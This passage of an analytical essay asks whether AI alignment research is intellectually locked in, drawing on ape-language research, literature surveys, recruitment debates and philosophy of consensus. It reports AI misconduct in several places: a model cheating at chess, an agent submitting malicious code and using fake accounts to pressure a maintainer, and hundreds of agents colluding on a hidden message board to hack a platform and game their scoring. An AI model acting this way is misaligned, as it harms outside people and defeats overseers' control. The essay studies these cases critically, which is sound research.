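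In late 2025, Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work, less than two years after the interviews in which interpretability was the most popular direction. A locked-in organisation would have carried on, so the pullback is evidence that at least one large employer could still change course. DeepMind acted like Kitcher's laboratory director, who can move a whole staff at once.

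But the retreat doesn't show that the earlier investment was the right size. If a third of the people could have discovered the method's limits just as quickly, the others could have been testing something else. The retreat also doesn't show that interpretability failed, because a company can have commercial reasons for dropping a project.

### Ape language and AI "scheming"

A more serious charge is that a close-knit community may have misread its own experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and their ten colleagues all worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

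Allen and Beatrix Gardner took an infant chimpanzee called Washoe from NASA's space programme and raised her like a child. She learned to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", as if she had invented a name for it. Francine Patterson taught a gorilla, Koko, more than 1,000 signs, and announced in 1978 that language was no longer unique to humans. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his own chimp, Nim Chimpsky, would travel with him to the African jungle and interpret for the apes there.

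Unlike the others, Terrace then documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers so that he could count the signs. After hours of watching the videos, he realised that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it. One famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Nim could have produced it by signing almost at random until he got what he wanted. After Terrace published these results, funders abandoned the field.

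This happened without an outsider joining the field. Terrace at first believed that apes could learn language, and he changed his mind because he collected better data. The ape researchers' monoculture was mainly one of method, since they all relied on vivid anecdotes instead of systematic counts.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming.

| Fault | In ape research | In research on scheming |
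|---|---|---|
| Reliance on anecdote | "Water bird" became famous, but nobody counted the combinations that made no sense | GPT-4 tried to hire and deceive a worker on the website TaskRabbit, but a researcher had suggested the site and did the browsing |
| Poor controls | Nobody worked out how often a sign would fit the situation by chance | Models gave wrong answers after researchers told or trained them to, which could be plain obedience |
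| Weak theory | Researchers assumed they would know language when they saw it | A model with contradictory instructions sometimes ignores one of them, and researchers call this resisting shutdown |
| Overinterpretation | Patterson called herself Koko's "mother", and collaborators accused her of reading too much into the signs | One paper used the word "pretending" 137 times, though it is unclear what pretence means for a system that can play any role |

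One proposed check on the shutdown studies is to tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model gives inconsistent answers as often as it does about shutdown, the original result is probably due to conflicting instructions rather than self-preservation.

Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the findings they examine. In one study, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a stronger program, and they agree that this was cheating. They object only to the study also counting surprising moves as attempts to cheat.

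They also point out that most of these papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a tight-knit community that had long argued that very powerful AI was near. They regard groupthink as a risk here but don't claim to have proved it. If they are right, the community neglected the mundane hypothesis that models were following instructions or making mistakes.

A year later, their own institute accidentally produced much stronger evidence. In July 2026 it was testing how well AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent),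 so the other models together accounted for 1 of the remaining 79.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) recounts that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) then replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

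This evidence lacks several of the faults in the table. The institute counted the incidents, compared models and ran follow-up experiments, and nobody had designed the original scenario to elicit attacks on strangers. The evidence also weakens the objection that models misbehave only when they are role-playing. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

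The incident fits the definition of scheming less well. Mythos 5 deceived people, but apparently to achieve the goal its evaluators had set. A sceptic like Terrace might suspect that it was trying anything that could complete the task, as Nim tried any sign that might bring an orange. That explanation refuted the claim that apes had learned language, but an AI agent that attacks strangers to finish a task is dangerous whatever the explanation. The remedy does depend on the explanation. Clearer limits and better containment might be enough for an overeager agent, but if a model had secret goals, developers would need a way to find them.

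The same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger from the rationalist community, called this "exactly what has been predicted".

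People who dismissed the alignment community's fears as science fiction now have a much weaker case, and the hypotheses the community concentrated on have turned out to be useful. But a successful prediction can't show that a field considered enough alternatives, just as the success of acid-reducing drugs didn't show that doctors understood ulcers. The agents' focus on their scores also looks more like reward hacking than a hidden long-term plan.

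METR's investigation came from within the community. Cotra and Greenblatt, two of its three contributors, were among the 17 interviewees, and Cotra had written Open Philanthropy's report on timelines. Their closeness to the subject is a reason to value accounts from people who began with different expectations, as the staff of the British institute arguably did. Cotra and Greenblatt could still be right, and the British incident provides separate evidence that agents will attack outsiders.

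### What the published research covers

Counting papers gives a broader view than interviews or single incidents. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) mapped 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,770 on AI ethics. Of the safety papers, 383 came from the pair's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which covered mainly peer-reviewed work, and the rest came from 35 organisations and individual researchers. The ethics papers came from two conferences. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories.

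The safety papers covered 56 kinds of risk, from flattery by chatbots to collusion between AI agents. The most common subjects were badly specified systems and the difficulty of monitoring what a model is doing. The largest group of proposed solutions concerned robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Much of this is ordinary engineering that requires no knowledge of longtermism. The coverage of collusion also shows that, before the Hugging Face attack, safety researchers had already considered dangers involving many agents as well as the single superintelligence of the founding texts.

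Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety papers almost never used participatory methods, in which people affected by a system help to design or judge it. Safety papers rarely proposed ways to reduce bias, and they covered AI's present effects on workers and the environment much less than the ethics papers did. The ethics papers had nothing on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Both fields worked on explaining models' decisions, improving benchmarks and learning what people value.

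The lack of participatory research is the best candidate for a real omission. Alignment researchers want AI to do what people intend, so one might expect them to ask more people what they intend. Hadfield made a similar point in her interview, arguing that safety researchers get norms and values wrong because they don't consult the social sciences. She said engineers often assume a fixed list of "human values", while social scientists think people produce norms by dealing with one another. If she is right, training an AI on a fixed list could fail in ways its designers wouldn't expect. This is a reason to test the idea, but nobody has yet shown that the omission led alignment researchers to a false conclusion.

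The map has limits that matter for this question. It leaves out blog posts, including those on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where critics would expect to find the narrowest thinking. It defines safety broadly enough to include research on how robots explore their surroundings. It also counts subjects rather than hypotheses. Papers on interpretability, monitoring and containment fall into three categories, but they may all assume that a model is trying to deceive its makers.

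A field can also consider dozens of possibilities and still concentrate most of its work on a few. Ecologists measure this kind of concentration with the effective number of types, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In an invented example with 56 categories, the effective number would be 56 if every category had the same share of papers. If half of all papers were in one category and the rest were spread evenly over the other 55, it would be about 3.9.

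Safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper over time, which could mean that the two fields are learning from each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may instead be making all papers sound alike. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* studies the same divide through co-authorship, which is harder for writing tools to distort. But even complete separation would be hard to judge, because two groups that never write together miss chances to learn from each other, yet their separation can also keep a rival idea alive, as it did for the doctors in Zollman's sparse networks.

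### Access, secrecy and commercial demand

Alignment research could be narrow because of which models researchers can access, rather than because they share a worldview. Researchers study the systems they can get, and private companies build the best ones. Krueger told Transformer that many people feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models. Some industry employees have hardly more access than academics, but the belief still influences where people apply for jobs.

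Availability also affects which future systems researchers plan for. Two interviewees thought the field should concentrate on language models, regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because people could at least experiment on them. This is a sensible use of limited time, but if everyone does it, nobody prepares for a different kind of system. Daniel Filan recalled that people once expected general intelligence to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, because it was the breakthrough everyone was excited about at the time. On this account, researchers of every background would converge on whatever was available.

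Companies also control what their employees publish. Firms including OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules around 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Any survey based on publications will miss the work that companies suppressed and the projects that employees never started because they expected to be refused permission to publish. The published literature could look narrower or more optimistic than the thinking inside the companies.

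Commercial demand is a third possibility. Companies have more use for research that makes a chatbot more dependable than for research that might conclude that they should stop. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists are too willing to let AI inherit the future, and have too many ties to AI companies to stop them. Carlsmith's move from the field's main funder to Anthropic is one such tie. Three of the 17 interviewees had milder worries, that safety researchers at these companies have reasons to want their employers to win the race, and that contracts limit what they can say, sometimes for life.

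Alexander points out that the heads of the leading companies were warning about AI before they had companies to promote, so commercial interests can't explain where the concern came from. Those interests could still influence what people do about it. A researcher who sincerely fears AI takeover might join a company and find that the projects with the most staff and computing power are the ones that also improve the product.

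These explanations predict different patterns. If worldview matters most, people who came to the field by different routes should choose different projects even when they share an employer and work with the same models. Non-profits with no product to sell should also be about as narrow as companies. If access or commercial demand matters most, colleagues should make similar choices whatever their backgrounds, and researchers who change employer should often change subject too. Linking career records to publication lists could test these predictions, but the studies described here don't do this. For now, the most direct evidence for any of these causes is the former employees' testimony about publication, which concerns company policy rather than belief.

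### The missing comparison

Even a perfect record of who worked on what would not show whether alignment research has considered too few hypotheses, because the field began only once, in one set of communities, and there is no second alignment field to compare it with. Azoulay's team, by contrast, could compare thousands of subfields that had lost a leading scientist with thousands that had not. If psychologists or safety engineers had founded alignment research instead, they might have noticed dangers that the actual founders missed. They might also have dismissed the possibility of uncontrollable AI, as most academics did for years, and left no one studying it.

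AI ethics is the closest thing to a comparison group for alignment research, since its researchers study the same technology but came from other disciplines. Its papers suggest that people with different backgrounds ask different questions. But many of these researchers joined the field because they already cared about those questions, so their papers can't show what they would have discovered if they had studied how to control powerful AI.

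In principle, researchers could estimate how many hypotheses nobody has thought of by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose two groups independently list the ways AI could go badly wrong. If each group lists 20 and they have 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10, or 40. Together they have named 30, so about 10 are still missing.

The method works only if the groups are independent. If both had learned the subject from the same few books, they might have 16 ideas in common. The estimated total would then be 20 × 20 / 16, or 25, and they would have named 24 of them. They would conclude that they had missed only one idea, even if the true total was still 40 and they had missed 16.

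## Should a field recruit people who share its values?

If the founders of alignment research had looked for recruits with other outlooks, the field might have considered more hypotheses, or it might have found no recruits. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), some people worried about superintelligent machines, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. A field in that position has good reason to look for people with unusual values, since few others will apply.

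### The case for shared values

A sensible outsider could dismiss the danger from AI, as the journalist Dylan Matthews once did. In 2015 he attended an effective altruism conference, found that most conversations were about AI, and wrote a critical article for Vox. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he recalls thinking that if the danger were serious, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now says he was badly wrong, because those institutions were worse at prediction than he had thought, or had less reason to try. Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, so he isn't a neutral witness. But his reasoning in 2015 was ordinary, and it would have kept most careful people out of the field.

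Shared values also make it easier to trust people whose work is hard to check. The funder of a two-year project on AI systems that don't exist yet can't easily tell from the results whether the researcher chose the most useful question or the easiest one to publish. This matters less if the researcher and the funder want the same thing.

Academic incentives can pull people away from useful work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave the example of David Roodman, who re-examined the research on whether imprisoning fewer people raises crime. Roodman found fatal flaws in about half of the best studies and concluded that reducing imprisonment from current levels would probably have no effect on crime. Journal after journal rejected his paper. Karnofsky thought they rejected it because it offered no new method or insight, although a policymaker would have found it valuable.

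Rapid growth can make a field lose sight of its purpose. If a group of 100 people doubles every year and nobody leaves, the original members make up an eighth of it after three years. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, has called this risk "dilution". It feared that an oversimplified version of the movement, or "a less aligned group of individuals", could come to dominate and make it harder to focus on the most important problems. CEA therefore wanted recruits who were "value-aligned" as well as talented.

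One member of the field has speculated that an AI safety organisation's values could be diluted if it hires outsiders for their expertise and connections and its most committed staff leave because they dislike the change in culture. By the time the organisation has real influence, few people there would still want to use it to prevent a catastrophe. A strict standard is also easier to relax later than to restore, which is a reason to start strict. In Kitcher's model, concentration is also better while a field is very small.

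These arguments were strongest when the field was tiny and unpopular. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent of whom agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Many AI researchers worry too, according to the surveys that Alexander cites.

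Agreeing with a pollster is much easier than changing career, but recruiters no longer need to rely on one movement to find people who take the problem seriously. Even CEA now emphasises expansion, and in *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, it aims to grow the movement sustainably.

### Cremer's objections and the replies

Carla Zoe Cremer argued against value-based recruitment in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, based on her experience of the movement from 2015 to 2020. She accepted that people who agree work together faster and more smoothly. But she worried that in a movement trying to work out what is good for everyone, this agreement would later lead to mistakes that nobody noticed.

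Cremer could find no public definition of "value-aligned". In different documents it seemed to mean supporting the movement, working on the most important problems, or sharing a "general worldview". With a standard this vague, recruiters can easily mistake similarity for competence, because applicants who read the same blogs and use the same jargon tend to sound clear-headed. A commenter replied that shared mannerisms save time and prevent misunderstandings. A field can get these benefits by teaching newcomers the jargon, so they are a poor reason to hire people who already know it.

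Cremer also thought the movement's moral views were suspiciously uniform. In its 2019 survey, 81 per cent of members favoured consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong, compared with 23 per cent of professional philosophers. Only 3 per cent favoured deontology, which holds that some duties apply whatever the consequences, compared with 25 per cent of philosophers. She acknowledged that the members might be right. One reply was that a movement devoted to doing the most good will naturally attract consequentialists. This is probably true, so a community can become uniform even if nobody screens applicants.

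Cremer also objected that members admired a few leaders for their intelligence and often adopted their conclusions without checking them. Some assumed that private documents circulating among the leaders contained the real justification for the movement's priorities. A newcomer who questioned a leader's choice risked looking too slow to understand it. Commenters pointed out that people in philosophy and machine learning also treat pioneers with awe, and one thought deference was most common among people on the edges of the movement. Cremer answered that she had called the behaviour harmful for a group with such large ambitions, not abnormal.

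Another commenter said that high-status members had persuaded him with arguments, and that he held no belief just because one of them held it. But someone who hears arguments mainly from one community can end up with a one-sided view even if he assesses each argument fairly.

Cremer thought these habits together made it harder to correct errors. Leaders moved between the organisations that gave out money and those that received it, and they funded people who thought like them. Outside critics got a proper hearing only if an influential insider found them plausible. Some members told her privately that they shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. She admitted she didn't know how strong the effect was, and her evidence was mostly her own experience.

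A later recollection gives her some support. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one person described a confidential talk in 2018 by people whom Open Philanthropy treated as close advisers. The speakers took seriously the possibility that powerful AI would come soon, but asked the audience to keep this secret because they feared that publicity would draw others into building it. Although they meant to reduce the danger, the secrecy kept outsiders from challenging the idea or offering evidence for it.

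The best reply to Cremer came from a commenter who argued that she had overestimated the movement's role. The commenter saw people working on extinction risk as an interest group that speaks up for the future but has no power to decide what it will be like. Almost every moral theory counts extinction as bad, so the group doesn't need to represent them all. This is a good answer to her worry about values, but people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still all have the wrong hypotheses about what is likely to cause it.

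### What the community got right and wrong

Matthews now has much more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI, because of their record. He mentions that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate forecasts at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. He also remembers meeting Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, at the 2015 conference. People tend to remember those who became important, so such memories probably make the community's judgement look better than it was.

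*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reduces this problem by scoring the predictions in a single document, a debate of about 700 pages from 2008 to 2013 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. "FOOM" was their word for an AI that improves itself fast enough to far surpass everything else within weeks or hours. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by Ben Garfinkel, adds an earlier failure, from Yudkowsky's late teens and early twenties. The table combines these sources with Matthews's examples.

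| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| AI could become hugely important and improve quickly (people at the 2015 conference) | Came true |
| Typing in facts by hand, as the Cyc project did, would not produce intelligent machines (Yudkowsky) | Came true |
| AI would arrive before anyone could copy a human brain onto a computer (Yudkowsky) | Right so far |
| Investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520bn in 2026 (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Too low, as spending is on course for $650bn to $700bn |
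| AI systems would rarely be able to share what they had learned or use each other's improvements (Yudkowsky) | Failed |
| Better algorithms would matter much more than computing power (Yudkowsky) | Failed |
| Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would probably kill everyone within a decade (Yudkowsky) | Failed |
| An AI with the right design would hardly need human knowledge (Yudkowsky) | Disputed, since one program mastered Go without studying human games, but language models learn from human writing |
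| Simple designs would cope with many kinds of task (Yudkowsky's later account of his view) | Too vague, as the debate contains no clear statement of it |

Hanson won three of the five predictions in the debate that were easiest to score, and Yudkowsky won two. The post concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall. But Hanson also made bad mistakes. He expected AI to be able to use Cyc's database long before it could use ordinary writing, and the reverse happened with language models. Nobody can yet score the prediction that gave the debate its name.

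Garfinkel admitted that he chose his examples because they were failures. His critics replied that anyone who makes big claims about a new subject will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often made no claims worth checking. One argued that Yudkowsky, though overconfident, was the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk between about 2004 and 2014. Garfinkel answered that originality and reliability are different things. For example, the first person to take seriously the idea that Covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did.

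Forecasts of when AI would arrive varied widely within the community. Yudkowsky complained in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had let bad forecasts guide its grants. He cited Cotra's 2020 report, which put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. One defender said around 2050 was still a reasonable median for the kind of AI Cotra had defined. Another had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 for their median dates for AGI. The answers ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle.

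Sharing values didn't lead these people to the same forecast. They were all concerned about AI but disagreed by up to 55 years about when it would arrive. However, a list of their private opinions doesn't show whether any of the dissenters controlled much money, which was Yudkowsky's question.

### Why being right about the danger is not enough

A successful prediction favours one hypothesis over another only if the other made that outcome less likely. Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine intelligence to be extremely important, so the rise of AI doesn't help us choose between their views. Yet by 2023 Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 99 per cent and Hanson put it below 1 per cent. A community can therefore deserve great credit for noticing a problem early, but that doesn't make it equally trustworthy about the problem's causes.

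Noticing a danger also doesn't tell anyone how to prevent it. In 2006 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was raising money to build a self-improving AI itself. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj argues that people who were right about the danger helped create it. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. They meant it as an alignment technique, but it also turned language models into useful assistants and so into products. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer on the next language model, although many colleagues doubted it would work.

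As henryaj concedes, others might have done all this anyway, and safety-minded people at the leading companies may have prevented some harm. But the example shows how hard it is to turn a correct warning into a correct plan. Matthews claims only that he was wrong in 2015 to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter so much, and he says the people he now admires disagreed about the dangers then and still do.

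### Can a field select for concern without selecting for a theory?

A compromise would be to recruit people who care about preventing an AI catastrophe, whatever they think would cause one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence about whether this is possible. Of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, mostly academics, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. So at least 26 per cent of the sample, or about a third of those who shared the concern, did so without endorsing this theory, which is one of the main ones in alignment research. 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, a basic term in the theory, or had only heard the name.

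But this was a weak test of concern. In the same survey, 43 per cent said that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. Those who thought the risks overstated were more likely to see future AI as a tool without its own goals and to think that people could always turn it off, while those who wanted more caution were more likely to see it as an agent that might escape control.

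A stricter test of concern would therefore also select for a theory, even if recruiters never asked about one. Suppose half of all applicants see AI as an uncontrollable agent. If a mild test admitted 90 per cent of them and 64 per cent of the others, 58 per cent of those admitted would hold the agent theory. If a strict test admitted 60 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others, that share would be 75 per cent. These rates are invented, but those for the mild test average 77 per cent, the survey's overall figure.

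Field's results are only a rough guide. About 10 per cent of the people he contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with safety concepts, but this doesn't show that learning the concepts would make them worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject.

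Other evidence suggests that serious concern can take many forms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, received votes from 26.8 per cent, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5 per cent. Hostile critics have noticed the variety too. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu defend their AI company against the charge that it endangers the world, and complain that no standard argument or single text unites the AI safety community.

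Selecting for shared values is difficult in practice because recruiters can't directly observe whether an applicant is concerned about AI's dangers. They ask applicants to explain their concern, and any explanation relies on a theory of why AI is dangerous. An applicant who describes a model with hidden goals will sound serious to a recruiter who believes in that danger, but one who worries that banks and courts will come to depend on systems nobody understands may seem to have missed the point.

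One effective altruist who was worried about dilution objected that a popular AI safety course covered discrimination, worker exploitation and invasions of privacy before what he called "real risks", and that some people had finished it without seeming to know about existential risk. If the course was meant to teach people about catastrophe, that is a serious failure. But his complaint also assumes that the other harms are not part of how a catastrophe might happen. A newcomer who rejected that assumption could fully share his purpose and still look to him like evidence of dilution.

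A field can reduce the problem by testing for concern about AI risk only in jobs that need it. That concern matters a great deal in someone who decides whether a worrying test result should delay a model's release, because colleagues may not be able to tell whether she took the danger seriously. It matters much less in someone who repeats a published experiment, since others can check the result. Nobody had to screen geophysicists for their interest in continental drift to get the data that settled the argument over it, and most of those who produced the data weren't trying to settle it.

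## How can lock-in be told from justified agreement?

When a field recruits people who already share its values, their agreement is hard to interpret. The evidence may have convinced each of them, or they may all have learned the subject the same way. We can't tell which by counting them, because when people tend to make the same mistakes, each additional opinion adds little evidence.

### Why a head count misleads

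The formula for research teams that make similar errors, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), also applies to individual opinions. It comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose n researchers estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has variance v, a measure of how far off they usually are, and any two people's errors have correlation r.

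1. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average of the n estimates has an error variance of v/n.
2. If the errors are correlated, the shared part doesn't cancel, and the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
3. Setting this equal to v/m gives the number of independent researchers, m, who would do equally well: m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

When r is 0.3, 100 researchers are equivalent to about 3.26 independent ones. Adding 900 more raises this only to 3.33, and no number of researchers could raise it above 1/r.

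| Correlation of errors | 10 researchers | 100 researchers | 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The formula assumes that everyone is equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the errors average out to zero. If the whole group shares the same bias, averaging does not remove it, and the group is worth even less than the table suggests. The formula also applies only to judgements, whereas one sound proof can settle a question however many people believed the opposite.

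Shared training is one reason experts' opinions correlate, but Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), found that correlation among the pieces of evidence matters most. In the simplest version of their model, two experts each rely on one different piece of evidence and make no random errors, so their opinions correlate exactly as strongly as the two pieces of evidence do. Two alignment researchers with opposite worldviews could therefore agree closely just because they ran their experiments on closely related models.

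An outsider's agreement can be stronger evidence than another insider's, even if the outsider is less skilled. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, showed that the best person to add to a group is often the one whose judgements differ most from the others'. If ten researchers' errors each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average is 0.55. Adding an eleventh researcher of the same kind lowers it only to about 0.545. If the eleventh is instead an outsider whose errors have a variance of 2 but are uncorrelated with theirs, it falls to about 0.47.

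Nobody can calculate r for a question whose answer is still unknown. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts' judgements of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, but those figures are not r, which measures only how strongly experts' errors are correlated. Two good doctors will agree about most patients because both are usually right. An outsider can't tell whether close agreement reflects accuracy or shared error without looking at how it came about.

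### Miller's conditions

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), treats this as a search for the best explanation of the agreement. People might agree because they know something, but they might also have been lucky, share a bias they can't detect, or have decided that a united front suits them. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists hid serious disagreements about safe doses when they signed a report on atomic radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

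Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation when a consensus meets three conditions. All three are matters of degree.

- The members share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their main terms. A 1994 United Nations conference on population failed this test, on one account, because delegates agreed on phrases such as "reproductive rights" while interpreting them differently.
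- Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, with different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

Miller argues with a thought experiment that the third condition matters even when the evidence is already varied. Suppose that population studies, chemical analyses and other research all indicate that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. You then learn that tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than the truth of the conclusion does.

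Even a diverse group can agree for bad reasons. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argued that different biases sometimes push people towards the same conclusion, and Miller accepts this. One of his examples is the acid theory of ulcers, which gained support independently from the belief that germs couldn't survive in the stomach and from drug companies' interest in selling antacids.

The presence of a few dissenters is also weak evidence either way. Miller imagines 100 people who each have a 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim. The chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6 per cent, and the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent. Some dissent is normal whether the majority is right or wrong, so critics of alignment research can't infer suppression from the small number of dissenters, and defenders can't cite those few as proof of openness.

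Alignment researchers partly meet the first condition. They share many methods, but Summerfield and colleagues found that researchers used words such as "pretending" and "resisting shutdown" without settling what those words mean for a language model. The second condition is easier to meet for claims about current models, which researchers can test in several ways, than for claims about superintelligence. They are weakest on the third condition. A conclusion supported only by people whom one foundation funded would resemble the tobacco case in structure, though a foundation that wants to prevent a disaster has less reason than a tobacco company to want a particular answer.

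A consensus that fails Miller's test may still be true, but the agreement gives outsiders no extra reason to believe the claim, so they have to examine the arguments themselves.

### Lakatos's criterion

Miller's conditions describe a consensus at one moment. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, looked at how a body of research changes when evidence goes against it. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) describes a research programme as a "hard core" of central claims surrounded by a belt of secondary assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep the core and change something in the belt. Lakatos thought this reasonable, since from the start every theory faces facts that don't fit it.

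A programme is progressive if its new versions predict facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it came back when he had said it would, after his death. A programme is degenerating if each new version only explains away the last failure, or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that revolution would come first to the most industrialised countries, and they explained afterwards why it had come to Russia.

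A prediction counts as new only if rival theories don't make it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a later amendment that also lets a known fact count as new if the theory wasn't designed to explain it. For example, Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for decades, although he had been working on other problems.

The founding theory of alignment has been through one such test. Its core claim is that a capable AI will tend to seek power whatever its goal. The theory also included expectations about how such an AI would be built, and several of these failed when language models turned out to learn from human writing and to need enormous computing power. Researchers kept the core claim and changed the rest. The revised theory then correctly predicted the AI agents' attacks of July 2026, which people who expected AI to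 remain a mere tool had not. But people who expected reward hacking also predicted the attacks, so they don't favour the core claim over that simpler explanation.

Lakatos's criterion works slowly and can be wrong. He said that one must "treat budding programmes leniently" because they may take decades to produce anything. In 1974 his colleague Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme that explained group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen sharply between generations of the same populations. Heredity couldn't explain the rise, and the environmental programme became the leading one.

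Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, argued that if funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered, and that if the criterion doesn't guide anyone's decisions, it hardly differs from having no rule. Lakatos replied that he was offering a way to appraise research, not advice to scientists or funders. But he insisted that people who stay with a struggling programme should admit its failures and keep the record public. This smaller demand is useful here because outsiders can check whether a field meets it.

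### Eight signs of lock-in

Miller's and Lakatos's ideas and the historical cases suggest eight signs of lock-in that an outsider could look for, though each can also appear in a field that is right.

1. The same people fund, review and advise. An investigator can list who holds each role and count the grants on which the reviewer and applicant have worked together. In Alzheimer's research, investors relied on the academics whose approach already led the field. A very young field will set off a false alarm, because hardly anyone else knows enough to review the work.

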